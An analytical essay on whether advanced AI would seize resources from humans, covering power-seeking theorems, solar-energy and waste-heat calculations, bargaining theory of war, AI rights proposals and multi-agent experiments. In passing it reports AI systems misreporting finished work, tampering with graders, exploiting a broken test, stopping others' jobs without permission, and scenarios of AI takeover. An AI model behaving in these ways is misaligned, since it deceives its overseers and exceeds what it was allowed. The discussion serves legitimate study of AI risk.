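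Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about the human region to some extent. Let Δ (delta) be the difference in value between the best and worst states of the region. If using the region's resources would gain the agent more than Δ, every optimal plan takes some of them. For example, the agent might reach a value of 100 without the region's resources and 130 with them, a gain of 30. If Δ is 20, the agent will take some. If Δ is 40, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent may or may not leave the region alone.

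The three theorems don't show that humans would be left with too little, since an agent that put a single solar panel in a desert would satisfy all of them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue for that conclusion with an example they call the Bit Universe.

In the Bit Universe, each region is a row of symbols. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to switch a 0 to a 1 or back. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, but it may give those in some regions more weight.

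Suppose the human region starts as 0110, which suits the people living there. The rest of the universe starts as 0000, and each 1 in it has a weight of 1.

| Weight of a 1 in the human region | Human region at the end | Rest of the universe at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 |
| 3 | 1111 | 1XXX |

With a weight of 0, the agent burns the whole human region and uses the energy elsewhere. With a weight of 3, it burns symbols elsewhere to fill the human region with 1s. It no longer strips the region, but it still erases the pattern people liked.

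These results depend on several features of the model. The agent always looks for the best plan, not just a good one. It values each region separately and considers only final states, so it can't object to stealing as such. Taking resources has to yield more than it uses, and in the Bit Universe burning a symbol uses nothing. The human region responds to the agent in a fixed way, so nobody in it can bargain or prepare a defence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can include rivals only if the agent can predict what those rivals will do.

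### How many agents are like this?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) finds the theorems unsurprising. He argues that an agent with no concern for humanity won't treat it well, just as he cares little about coffee beans and grinds them every morning. The argument for AI risk, he says, requires the stronger claim that agents with a wide range of goals would pursue resources far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

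Thorstad also points out that someone has to set the weight on the human region, presumably the people who design the agent. If they made it large, the agent would move resources into the human region. Alternatively, they could have the agent estimate the probability that humans would consider an act morally acceptable, at least in the sense of not catastrophic, and multiply the act's value by that probability. If the plan worth 130 had only a 50 per cent chance of being acceptable, it would count as 65, and the agent would prefer the harmless plan worth 100.

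Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show how common dangerous agents would be. They describe what an agent will do given its values, not which values it will have. But giving the human region a large weight isn't much of a safeguard, because in the Bit Universe it leads the agent to remake that region instead of stripping it. Designers would need to give the agent the right values for the region, including a preference for 0110.

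Writing those values down is also harder in practice than in a theoretical model. Developers train AI systems and then find out how they behave. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper that proposes training AI systems to want less, describes current methods as "blunt instruments" that give developers no fine control over an AI's preferences.

### Is there enough in space?

Some people think an AI would leave humans alone because far more resources are available elsewhere. The physicist Frank Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, argues that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AI systems could expand into the whole universe. He expects them to leave the Earth for good, as most humans left the East African Rift Valley, where our species began. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* reports a similar prediction by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who notes that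 less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth.

Humans spread to new places without abandoning the Rift Valley, though. Millions of people live there today, and Kenya generates much of its electricity from the heat underneath it.

Bardi gives a more detailed version of the argument. He expects AI systems to live mostly in a ring of satellites around the Earth, each with its own solar panels. Panels produce much more power in space, so an AI with a limited number would put them in orbit. The AI systems would keep some panels near the equator to power mines for materials that are rare in space, perhaps copper, and humans would have the temperate and polar regions. Lifting minerals off the Earth takes a lot of energy, which would make the Moon and the asteroids attractive sources. Bardi adds that AI systems might buy organic compounds that living cells make more cheaply than factories,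 which would give them a reason to keep the climate stable.

This division of territory is plausible while panels are scarce. But an AI that could build more panels would eventually run out of better places to put them. The Sun's total output is about 2.2 billion times what reaches the Earth. An AI that already collected as much sunlight as the Earth receives would capture all of the Sun's output after doubling its collectors about 31 times, which would take about 31 years at one doubling a year.

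Materials might run short before sunlight does. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) examines how much of the Sun's power a shell of solar panels could collect, given the materials in the solar system. It describes a partial shell that would collect 4 per cent, using 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. An AI building on that scale could be short of rock and metal, and the Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets. The Earth's gravity would be a modest obstacle to such an AI, because taking the whole planet apart would need roughly as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week.

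### The price of a little sunlight

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to Tipler that an agent doesn't have to choose between the Earth and the asteroids, because it can take both. Anyone who claims that it would leave the Earth alone has to show that stripping the planet would use more resources than it yields. They doubt that it would, because every square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, 10⁸ joules in living things, about ten days' worth of sunlight.

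Yudkowsky makes the same reply in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He compares the Earth's share of sunlight with a sum of money. The Earth is a disc with a radius of 6.4 million metres, seen from 150 billion metres away, so the fraction of the Sun's output that it intercepts is

π(6.4 × 10⁶)² / 4π(1.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is $77. His wealth doesn't mean he will give you $77, because he would also have to want to.

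The comparison becomes clearer if we write down what the agent gains and loses. Let e be the Earth's share of everything the agent could have, c the cost of taking it, and v the value the agent places on sparing it, all as fractions of the same total. If the agent's values rise in proportion to its resources, it takes the Earth when

e − c > v

If the total is the Sun's output, e is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If collecting the Earth's sunlight used up half the energy gained, c would be half of e, and the agent would spare the Earth only if v were at least 2.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is a tiny amount of concern, but an indifferent agent would not spare the Earth because its v is zero.

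If the agent could use a thousand stars like the Sun, e would fall to 4.5 × 10⁻¹³. But c would fall by the same factor, because the same amount would be divided by a larger total, so an indifferent agent would still take the Earth. A larger universe helps only if the agent would give up a fixed share of whatever it has. For example, an agent willing to give up a trillionth of its resources (10⁻¹²) to spare the Earth would do so if it had a thousand Suns, but not if it had only one.

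Keeping people alive could take much less energy than sparing all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The farmland for a bare diet covers a little under 1 per cent of the Earth's surface and receives about 3.5 × 10⁻¹² of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky calculates that 8 billion human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. He argues that an AI that wanted to keep humans alive could do so even in a small solar system, so the size of the solar system has very little bearing on whether humans would survive.

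### Preferences that can be satisfied

An agent has *satiable preferences* if a limited amount of resources can meet them fully or almost fully. Return to the data centre that shares 100 megawatt-hours a day with a village, and suppose it has 90 of them. If the data centre's values rise in proportion to its supply, the last 10 would add a tenth of the most it could ever have. Now suppose instead that the value of w megawatt-hours is

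1 − e^(−w/10)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. This curve rises steeply at first and then flattens out. At 90 megawatt-hours the value is 0.99988, and at 100 it is 0.99995, so the last 10 add less than a hundredth of 1 per cent.

A small risk would therefore deter the second kind of data centre. If a data centre risked losing everything it had by trying to take the village's power, the first kind would try whenever the chance of that loss was below 10 per cent, and the second only if it was below about 1 in 13,000.

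*Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems to have values of this shape. In its main example, an AI believes it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to make it cooperate. If it instead values w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), $394 gives it 98 per cent of the maximum possible value, so offering that much is enough, provided the AI thinks there is at least a 51 per cent chance that humans will pay. But the offer fails if the AI is surer of winning than of being paid, as an extremely powerful AI might be.

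Having enough removes most of an agent's motive for taking more, but gives it no reason to leave the rest alone. Suppose the rest of the Bit Universe had started as 1111. An agent indifferent to the human region would neither gain nor lose by burning it, and by Theorem 1 burning it and leaving it intact would both be optimal.

An AI with a modest-sounding goal may still benefit from ever more resources. The reward of Cohen's agent can never exceed 1, but every extra joule makes that reward slightly more certain. Even when each individual needs only a limited amount, a growing population can use up what is available. A single *Paramecium* can eat only so much, but *P. aurelia* still used up the food in Gause's tubes because each cell divided in two once it had eaten enough. Similarly, a million AI systems that each needed few resources could leave enough for humans, but only if something also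 limited their number.

Yudkowsky doubts that companies would settle for AI systems that want few resources. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Resources that one AI leaves unused would also be available to the next, so a single system with an unlimited appetite could take everything the others left. This seems to be his best argument, because it doesn't require any particular AI to be insatiable.

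Yudkowsky's argument from training is weaker. In a security test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret text, but a fault in the test kept the software from starting. The model found another fault, used it to start the software itself, and got the text. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that training on hard problems produces systems that "go hard". The test does show persistence, but the task had an end, and a system that persists at such a task won't necessarily seek ever more resources.

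A third argument concerns agents that *satisfice*, meaning they accept any plan that is good enough. Yudkowsky warns that one way to get a good enough result is to build a second agent that maximises, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the same warning. Yudkowsky compares this to a lazy person who finds it easiest to have energetic genies do the work. An agent that satisfices could also choose a harmless plan, so the argument shows that satisficing doesn't guarantee safety, but not that it is likely to fail.

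### Shade and heat

An AI could leave every field on Earth alone and still make the planet unlivable. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors inside Earth's orbit, little visible light would reach the planet. Some of the energy would still arrive as infrared, but plants can't grow on infrared alone.

Peters finds that life could continue on the Earth only if the shell lay outside the Earth's orbit. His partial shell would be at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and would warm the Earth by less than 3 °C. Sunlight there is about 4.5 times weaker than at the Earth, so the AI would need about 4.5 times the panel area for the same power. That is a far greater burden than giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its power, though an AI could avoid it by building closer in and leaving a gap for the Earth.

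On the Earth itself, the problem would be waste heat. According to Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, human energy use currently releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added trap 2.7 watts, so waste heat is a minor problem today. Balbi and Lingam estimate its effect by balancing the energy that reaches the surface against the energy that leaves. If Q is the waste heat per square metre, S the strength of sunlight (1,361 watts per square metre) and A the fraction of it that the planet reflects (0.3), the temperature T rises by

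ΔT = T × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

Warming the Earth's surface by 3 degrees from its average of about 288 kelvin would take about 10 watts of waste heat per square metre, or 250 times today's level. If energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, waste heat would reach that level in about 550 years, and Balbi and Lingam find that the planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

Faster growth leaves much less time. Data centres today release only about 0.0001 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. But if their electricity use kept growing by 17 per cent a year, as it did in 2025, their heat alone would warm the Earth by 3 degrees in about 73 years. Few things grow at that rate for so long, but the calculation shows how quickly an AI that kept expanding on the Earth could become a danger without wanting anything that humans have.

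The amount of warming also depends on where the energy comes from. Nuclear power adds heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that was arriving anyway, and they warm the planet mainly by reflecting less of it. If panels reflect 10 per cent of sunlight and the planet reflects 30 per cent, the extra heat is about 22 per cent of the power the panels capture. All the energy beamed down from space would add heat. Bardi's plan therefore protects the climate only if the computers move into space along with the panels.

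### Would slight concern for humans be enough?

If an AI would give up so little by sparing the Earth, even a weak preference for keeping humans alive might be enough. In a discussion of Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay about an AI that is entirely indifferent to humans, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that total indifference is unlikely. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in.

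Arnault is also a less discouraging example than he first appears. He has given about $100 million to charity, according to a comment on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the version of Yudkowsky's essay on the forum LessWrong. Another comment points out that humans would be more like the founder of a small firm that Arnault had seized and made hugely profitable. If the founder asked to keep the $77 a year the firm used to earn, that wouldn't be asking for a gift.

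Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, a delay that would lose it less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth's environment would set the AI back more than keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boiled, so an AI that cared only slightly about humans might choose the shelter.

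Redwood Research lists three situations in which faint concern wouldn't save most people:

- The AI is impatient, so a month's delay matters a great deal to it.
- Several AI systems are racing each other and can't agree to slow down.
- The AI never gets round to such a minor priority.

The race is the most worrying of these because it puts AIs that care about humans at a disadvantage. A month's delay would hardly matter to an AI with no rivals, but a rival with a month's lead might end up with most of the universe.

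The notes give about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction if AI systems take over, and an expected death toll of about half of all people. These are rough guesses. One reader who accepted the general reasoning gave no more than a 10 to 15 per cent chance that AI systems would care even a little.

Slight concern can also mean two different things. In a comment on the notes, *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"*, a reader objects that an AI might care slightly about humans and still give them nothing, because it always prefers to spend the resources on something else. The reply is that the notes define slight concern as a willingness to spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. The conclusion follows from that definition, but the definition also makes it harder to say how likely such concern is. In the earlier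 inequality, v has to be a share of the agent's total, because a small fixed amount doesn't grow as the agent gets richer.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that an AI would have to care about humans in exactly the right way. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise edit them first, or keep them only as simulations. If it counted all living things as people, it might build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay adds that an AI that devoted a trillionth of its concern to weaker beings' wishes might devote another trillionth to enjoying their suffering.

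This objection weakens the case for a good future more than the case for survival. Many kinds of concern for humans would lead an AI to keep some people alive, but few would lead it to leave them in charge of their own lives on a planet they recognised. Christiano's argument was about whether people would die, and he estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill billions.

### What present AI systems seem to want

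Much of what researchers have observed in current AI systems looks more like cutting corners than seeking unlimited resources. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that these systems oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. A system that wanted unlimited resources could hide it, but quitting halfway through a long task isn't an obvious sign of wanting them.

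Some systems do seem to want high scores, such as the 1,200 OpenAI agents that put much of their effort into fooling or tampering with their grader. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that such a wish could be easy to satisfy. Developers could promise an AI a high score as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control, much as societies try to make sure nobody has to steal to eat. But if a tenth of the AI's motivation were a desire for power, it would still act on that desire after the rest was satisfied. A vastly superhuman AI might also prefer to secure its score by itself, as Cohen's agent does.

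Asking an AI what it wants doesn't reliably show what it wants. The proposal's writer offered Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, a choice of rewards that included a $50 donation to charity, and it generally denied having preferences of its own. In one run, a summary of its reasoning included a statement that it wasn't secretly seeking reward, so it may have thought that admitting it wanted a reward would be unwelcome.

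*Risk-Averse AIs* proposes that companies measure how their systems choose between a certain payment and a gamble for a larger one. If a system cared less and less about each extra dollar, its choices would be more direct evidence of this than anything it said about itself. But experimenters can offer only what they have. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody has ever offered the universe to the people who appear to have no great ambitions, and these experiments likewise can't test how a system would choose if it could gain that much.

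## Does competition over resources lead to fighting?

Land has always been finite, yet most countries are at peace with their neighbours most of the time. A permanent shortage can't explain why a war starts in one year and not another. Scarcity also gives both sides a reason not to fight, because fighting uses up resources they could have shared.

### Why a deal should beat a fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments go to war even when they understand the harm it will do. He thought the common answer, that each side expects to gain more than it loses, left the main question open, because a side that expects to do well in a war can also demand a good deal without one.

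Suppose an AI and humanity both want resources worth 100. If they fight, the AI has a 90 per cent chance of taking everything, and the fighting does 5 worth of damage to each side. On average, fighting is worth 90 − 5 = 85 to the AI and 10 − 5 = 5 to humans. Any split that gives the AI between 85 and 95 is therefore better for both. For example, if they agree on 90 for the AI and 10 for humans, each side is 5 better off on average than if they fought.

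If the resources are worth 1 in total, p is the AI's chance of winning, and a and h are the costs of war to the AI and humans, both sides prefer any deal that gives the AI a share between

p − a and p + h

The width of this range equals the combined losses from fighting. A stronger AI gets a larger share, but neither its strength nor greater scarcity removes the range. If scarcity raised the value of the same resources to 200, the AI would accept anything above 175 and humans anything above 15, which still leaves 10 to bargain over.

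Fearon's argument depends on the assumptions that both sides know there is a true probability of victory, that neither likes gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the resources in any proportion.

### How bargaining fails

The range can disappear if both sides are optimistic. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 90 per cent and humans put theirs at 40, the AI wants at least 85 and humans want at least 35, 120 in total. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how well the Japanese army could fight. Fearon points out that the Russians would have had no reason to believe the Japanese if they had said so, and that explaining how they planned to win might have lost Japan the advantage.

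A side may also knowingly risk a war because it doesn't know how much the other would suffer. Say the AI thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that war would do humans damage worth 8 and a 40 per cent chance that the damage would be only 2. Humans would accept a demand for 92 in either case, but they would accept a demand for 98 only if the damage would be 8. Demanding 98 therefore gives the AI a 60 per cent chance of getting 98 and a 40 per cent chance of a war worth 85 to it. That averages 92.8, which is more than 92, so the AI demands 98. Humans can't prevent this by announcing that the damage would be only 2, because they would say the same if it would be 8. Fearon proves that, in a game of this kind, such announcements don't change the risk of war.

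Some prizes are hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, arose from a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon thinks few disputes are like this, since one side can usually pay the other, or they can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that the underlying problem with indivisible prizes is trust. Both sides would be better off with a lottery that had the same odds as a war, but the loser might go to war anyway. Energy and land are much easier to divide than a throne.

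In a *commitment problem*, a deal that is good for both sides fails because one of them would have a reason to break it later. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. The prospect of meeting again doesn't help, because a dead victim can't retaliate.

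An advantage from attacking first creates the same difficulty. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 96 per cent if it attacks first and 84 per cent if humans do. To hold back, the AI needs at least 91 per cent of the resources and humans need at least 11 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent, so no split will satisfy both. A stable deal can exist only if the gap between the two chances, here 12 percentage points, is smaller than what the two sides would together lose by fighting, here 10 points. Fearon doubts that this problem has often caused a war by itself. In July 1914 the European powers thought that striking first gave a large advantage, but they had been living in peace with the same weapons.

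Changes in power are a more common problem. Suppose the resources bring in 100 a year for ten years, the winner of a war takes everything from then on, and fighting costs humans 5. Humans have an even chance of winning now but only a 10 per cent chance from next year. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 5 = 495 to them. If they wait, the AI could give them the whole 100 in the first year, but after that it would have no reason to give them more than the 0.1 × 900 − 5 = 85 they could get by fighting. Waiting therefore brings them at most 185, so they attack. An even split for all ten years would have been worth 500 to each side, but the AI cannot commit to keeping that split once it is stronger.

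Humans in this example attack because of the peace they would have to accept, not because they fear the AI will attack them next year. A slower decline in their chance of winning would be less dangerous. If it fell by 5 percentage points a year, waiting could bring them up to 100 + (0.45 × 900 − 5) = 500, slightly more than fighting would. They would then have no reason to attack in any year, even though their chance would be down to 5 per cent by the tenth.

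### When the AI is almost certain to win

Avoiding a war doesn't guarantee that humans will have enough to live on. With the original prize of 100 and a cost of 5 to each side, the deals that are better than fighting for both sides change as follows.

| AI's chance of winning | Value of fighting to the AI | Value of fighting to humans | What a deal could leave humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 45 | 45 to 55 |
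| 90% | 85 | 5 | 5 to 15 |
| 97% | 92 | −2 | 0 to 8 |
| 100% | 95 | −5 | 0 to 5 |

Once the AI is certain to win, humans can secure at most 5, the amount the AI would lose by fighting. They could also end up with nothing, because even that would be better for them than suffering the damage of a war and losing it.

If humans need 8 to feed everyone, the AI has a reason to leave them that much only while its chance of winning is below 97 per cent. If it is certain to win, the best deal available would feed five-eighths of them, so many people could die even without a war. Overwhelming strength could also lead to war, because people who expect to starve under a deal may prefer to fight, however poor their chances. That would break Fearon's assumption that neither side likes gambling.

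When the AI is sure it would win, humans can get enough only if fighting them would take more of its resources than feeding them. This could protect humans even from an AI that doesn't care about them. An AI that controlled most of the Sun's energy output could feed everyone with a tiny fraction of it, and even a small war might take more than that. But such an AI might also be able to win using almost none of its resources.

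### Would humans and AI be able to bargain?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that bargaining is more likely to fail between humans and AI than between countries. The paper is about AI with roughly human-level power. Goldstein accepts that the bargaining model does not apply to a vastly stronger AI, just as it does not apply to people stepping on anthills.

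The two sides might disagree about who would win, because nobody has ever fought a war against AI. A test can measure how many exam questions a system answers correctly, but there is no obvious way to convert that score into a chance of victory. Biological weapons might do nothing to software, and a system may behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training. Some people may also assume that they would win and never accept that they need to bargain with an AI.

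Goldstein also expects large shifts in power, because AI systems improve with more data and computation, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may come to improve themselves. Some deals would also shift power. Letting an AI improve itself a little would make it a little stronger, while an AI that accepted an off switch would become weaker.

A deal over chips or electricity could have the same effect, since an AI can use both to become more capable. Fearon's example is Finland, which the Soviet Union invaded in 1939 after the Finns refused to give up some tiny islands, partly because they feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. But Fearon notes that this problem causes war only if even the smallest possible concession would suddenly make one side much stronger. An island is hard to hand over gradually, but humans could supply electricity a megawatt at a time and stop if the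 AI broke the deal.

Goldstein's third concern is that a war might be hard to limit. In the paper's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without restraint. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Enemies often limit their wars using *focal points*, limits so obvious that each expects the other to notice them, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and ordinary weapons. But an AI might have no civilians or territory, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry, for example by giving AI systems Antarctica or by pairing each human city with a cluster of computers that humans would destroy if AI attacked the city.

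The argument about shifting power seems the most convincing of the three. The ten-year example shows that a single large jump can ruin a deal, and AI capabilities have recently grown much faster than most countries' armies do. Goldstein proposes capping this growth, which would address the problem directly if humans could enforce the cap.

The argument about information is weaker. Goldstein acknowledges that an outcome can be hard to predict without the two sides disagreeing about it. Goldstein adds that humans and AI might interpret the same evidence differently, but by Fearon's strict definition, rational parties with the same evidence would reach the same estimate. This makes it an argument about mistakes, which could still start a war. The missing focal points may also be less of a problem than they appear, because language models learn from human writing and would probably recognise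 the limits that people have respected. However, an AI with no cities may have little to lose by ignoring those limits.

Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular war begins is largely a matter of chance. Goldstein's reasons could therefore make war more likely without making it probable. Goldstein, quoted in The Debrief's *Conflict or Coexistence?*, says that conflict will become rational for AI systems once they control enough resources to have a good enough chance of success. But a better chance of success also lets them bargain for a better deal, so by Fearon's reasoning it isn't enough to explain a war.

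Dividing the resources may not be enough to prevent conflict. Totschnig (2025) argues in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* that an AI might try to eliminate humans because it sees them as a threat to its existence.

### Giving AI systems the right to trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a way to make peace more valuable to both humans and AIs. They start from current law, under which companies own their AI systems and may delete or retrain them. They count deletion and retraining as attacks because both stop the AI from pursuing its goals. The payoffs in their model are as follows.

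| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

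Salib and Goldstein suggest that giving an AI the right not to be deleted might raise its payoff from obeying humans to 1,500, so that it would rather obey than fight. But they think humans couldn't credibly promise to respect the right as AI systems grew stronger, and that small changes in the payoffs could undo the benefit. For example, a stronger AI that expected 1,600 from a war would fight. Peace would also depend on humans exploiting the AI, because if they left it alone, it could gain 5,000 by attacking.

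They recommend letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it. But humans could, for instance, give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Each exchange would benefit both sides, and a war would end all future exchanges.

With the payoffs in the table, trade would have to be worth more than 2,000 to each side for peace to be better than a surprise attack. Even then, a side that expected an attack would do better to attack too, because it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade can therefore make peace stable, but both sides still have to trust each other enough to begin. Fearon thinks two countries in this position could usually solve the problem by talking. Goldstein's worries about focal points suggest that humans and AI might find it harder.

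The larger difficulty is that trade may do less to prevent war as AI improves. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage could keep human work valuable for longer than many people expect, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will be worth much. The gains from trading with humans might shrink as the AI's chance of winning a war rises. AI systems could also spend their profits from this trade on more computers, which could shift power towards them. In Korinek's model, machines with property rights could end up with all the land without any war.

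Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to moderately powerful AI and say that an overwhelmingly strong system might not need anything from humans. Their proposal would probably be most useful while AI systems could do serious damage but still depended on people for things they wanted. If it worked, humans would need to use that time to secure resources of their own.

### What animal contests suggest

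Biologists have asked why animals competing for food or territory so often make do with threats. In the *hawk–dove game*, a hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a dove makes a display but retreats if the other attacks. If the prize is worth 10 and an injury costs 40, the average payoffs are:

- −15 each when two hawks meet
- 10 for the hawk and 0 for the dove when a hawk meets a dove
- 5 each when two doves meet

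Hawks do well when nearly everyone else is a dove, and badly when hawks are common. The population settles at one-quarter hawks, which is the value of the prize divided by the harm from an injury. Hawks and doves then both average 3.75. If the prize becomes more valuable, the share of hawks rises, and if its value exceeds the harm from an injury, everyone is a hawk.

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof suggested in 2025 that humans and AI might reach a similar balance. An AI that pursued its aims aggressively might provoke humans to regulate or disconnect it, while restraint on both sides could lead to cooperation. But the mixture of hawks and doves arises in a single population whose members all meet each other. When two populations meet only each other, the stable outcome is that one becomes all hawks and the other all doves, which avoids fighting but leaves the doves with none of the prize.

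In a war of attrition, the rival that holds out longer wins the prize. In the standard version with equally matched rivals, each chooses at random how long to hold out, and on average their combined losses from waiting equal the value of the prize. If one side loses less by waiting, the other may do better to give up at once. That would favour AI systems, which can endure a shortage more easily than people can.

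Doreswamy and Horstmanshof illustrate these games with a simulation of health policy decisions, which offers little evidence about contests for land or energy. They scored each of the human player's traits by how many of eight research papers mention it. Rationality scores 0.88, for example, because seven of the eight mention it. They assumed the AI's scores for learning and autonomy. Anthropic's model Claude tends to cooperate in the simulation, but they had already given it a relatively high score for cooperation.

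### When one side's power is the other's loss

A mathematical result from AI research comes closer to implying that capable agents must struggle over power. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos defines an agent's power as the most it could achieve if everyone else kept their current strategies, averaged over the goals it might have. The result applies to *constant-sum games*, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The players' powers add up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only if every player is already making the best possible response to the others.

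For example, suppose an AI and a person each drive to one of two fuel depots. If they choose the same depot, the AI gets fuel worth 100, and if they choose different ones, the person gets it. If both always go to the northern depot, the AI can get 100 by continuing to go there, and the person could get 100 by switching to the southern one, so their powers add up to 200. If both choose at random, neither can get more than 50 on average, so their powers add up to 100.

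In the first case, each could exploit the other's predictable behaviour. Good players don't leave such openings, so one of them can gain power only if the other loses it. Stavrianos suggests that power therefore becomes scarcer as agents become more capable. One commenter on the post found the result rather obvious, since playing better at a game that only one side can win leaves the opponent fewer chances.

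The result depends on the game being constant-sum, but a dispute that could end in war isn't, because fighting reduces the total to be shared. In Fearon's model, the two sides share 100 if they make a deal but only 90 if they fight. In a constant-sum game, no deal could make both sides better off than fighting, so the theorem leaves out the main reason for keeping the peace. It also doesn't imply that the players will use force, since peaceful games such as chess are constant-sum too.

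A follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats constant-sum games as one extreme and games in which all players want the same outcome as the other. In the second kind, the best plan for one player is the best for everyone. Humans and an AI would probably be somewhere in between. A later note on Stavrianos's post warns against treating the rewards used in training as an AI's goals, which makes it harder to apply the theorem to real systems.

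### Experiments with AI agents

In a 2017 game from the AI company DeepMind, two AI agents gathered apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from play. They learned to leave each other alone when apples were plentiful and to fire more often when apples were scarce. Agents with larger neural networks fired more often at every level of scarcity.

In Neural MMO, a larger game that OpenAI released in 2019, agents had to find food and water and could attack each other. When several populations trained together, they spread out across the map and avoided one another, much as species reduce competition by occupying separate niches. So scarcity led to more attacks in the apple game but more separation in Neural MMO. Agents in the apple game couldn't move elsewhere or make a deal, which are two of the main alternatives to fighting.

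The agents in both games learned from scratch, whereas language models start with a lot of knowledge about how people behave. In 2025, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami placed language models in a version of Sugarscape, a simulated landscape where agents have to collect energy to survive. The agents often shared when energy was plentiful. When it was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked more than 80 per cent of the time. Other models were less aggressive, so scarcity alone didn't determine what an agent did.

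More recent experiments use shortages that AI agents already face at work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave between 4 and 16 simulated researchers an agent each and one overnight computing budget to share. In one case, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens (the units of text a language model processes), but the budget was 100 million. Each agent had information on which of its own user's jobs were urgent, and the agents had to decide together which jobs to run.

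Paliskara and colleagues compared the value of the completed work with the highest value possible on the same budget. The table gives the averages for two of Anthropic's models over 25 such scenarios.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that can't | 7% | 2% |

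The total supply was the same in every arrangement, so the differences came from how the agents shared it. Much of the loss involved agents doing nothing or teams spending tokens on jobs they never finished. In teams of four, 66 per cent of the Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, but in teams of 16, only 10 per cent did.

Some agents did interfere with each other. Those based on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, on average. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because the interference freed tokens for more valuable work. Developers who judge agents only by the group's results could therefore find interference hard to discourage.

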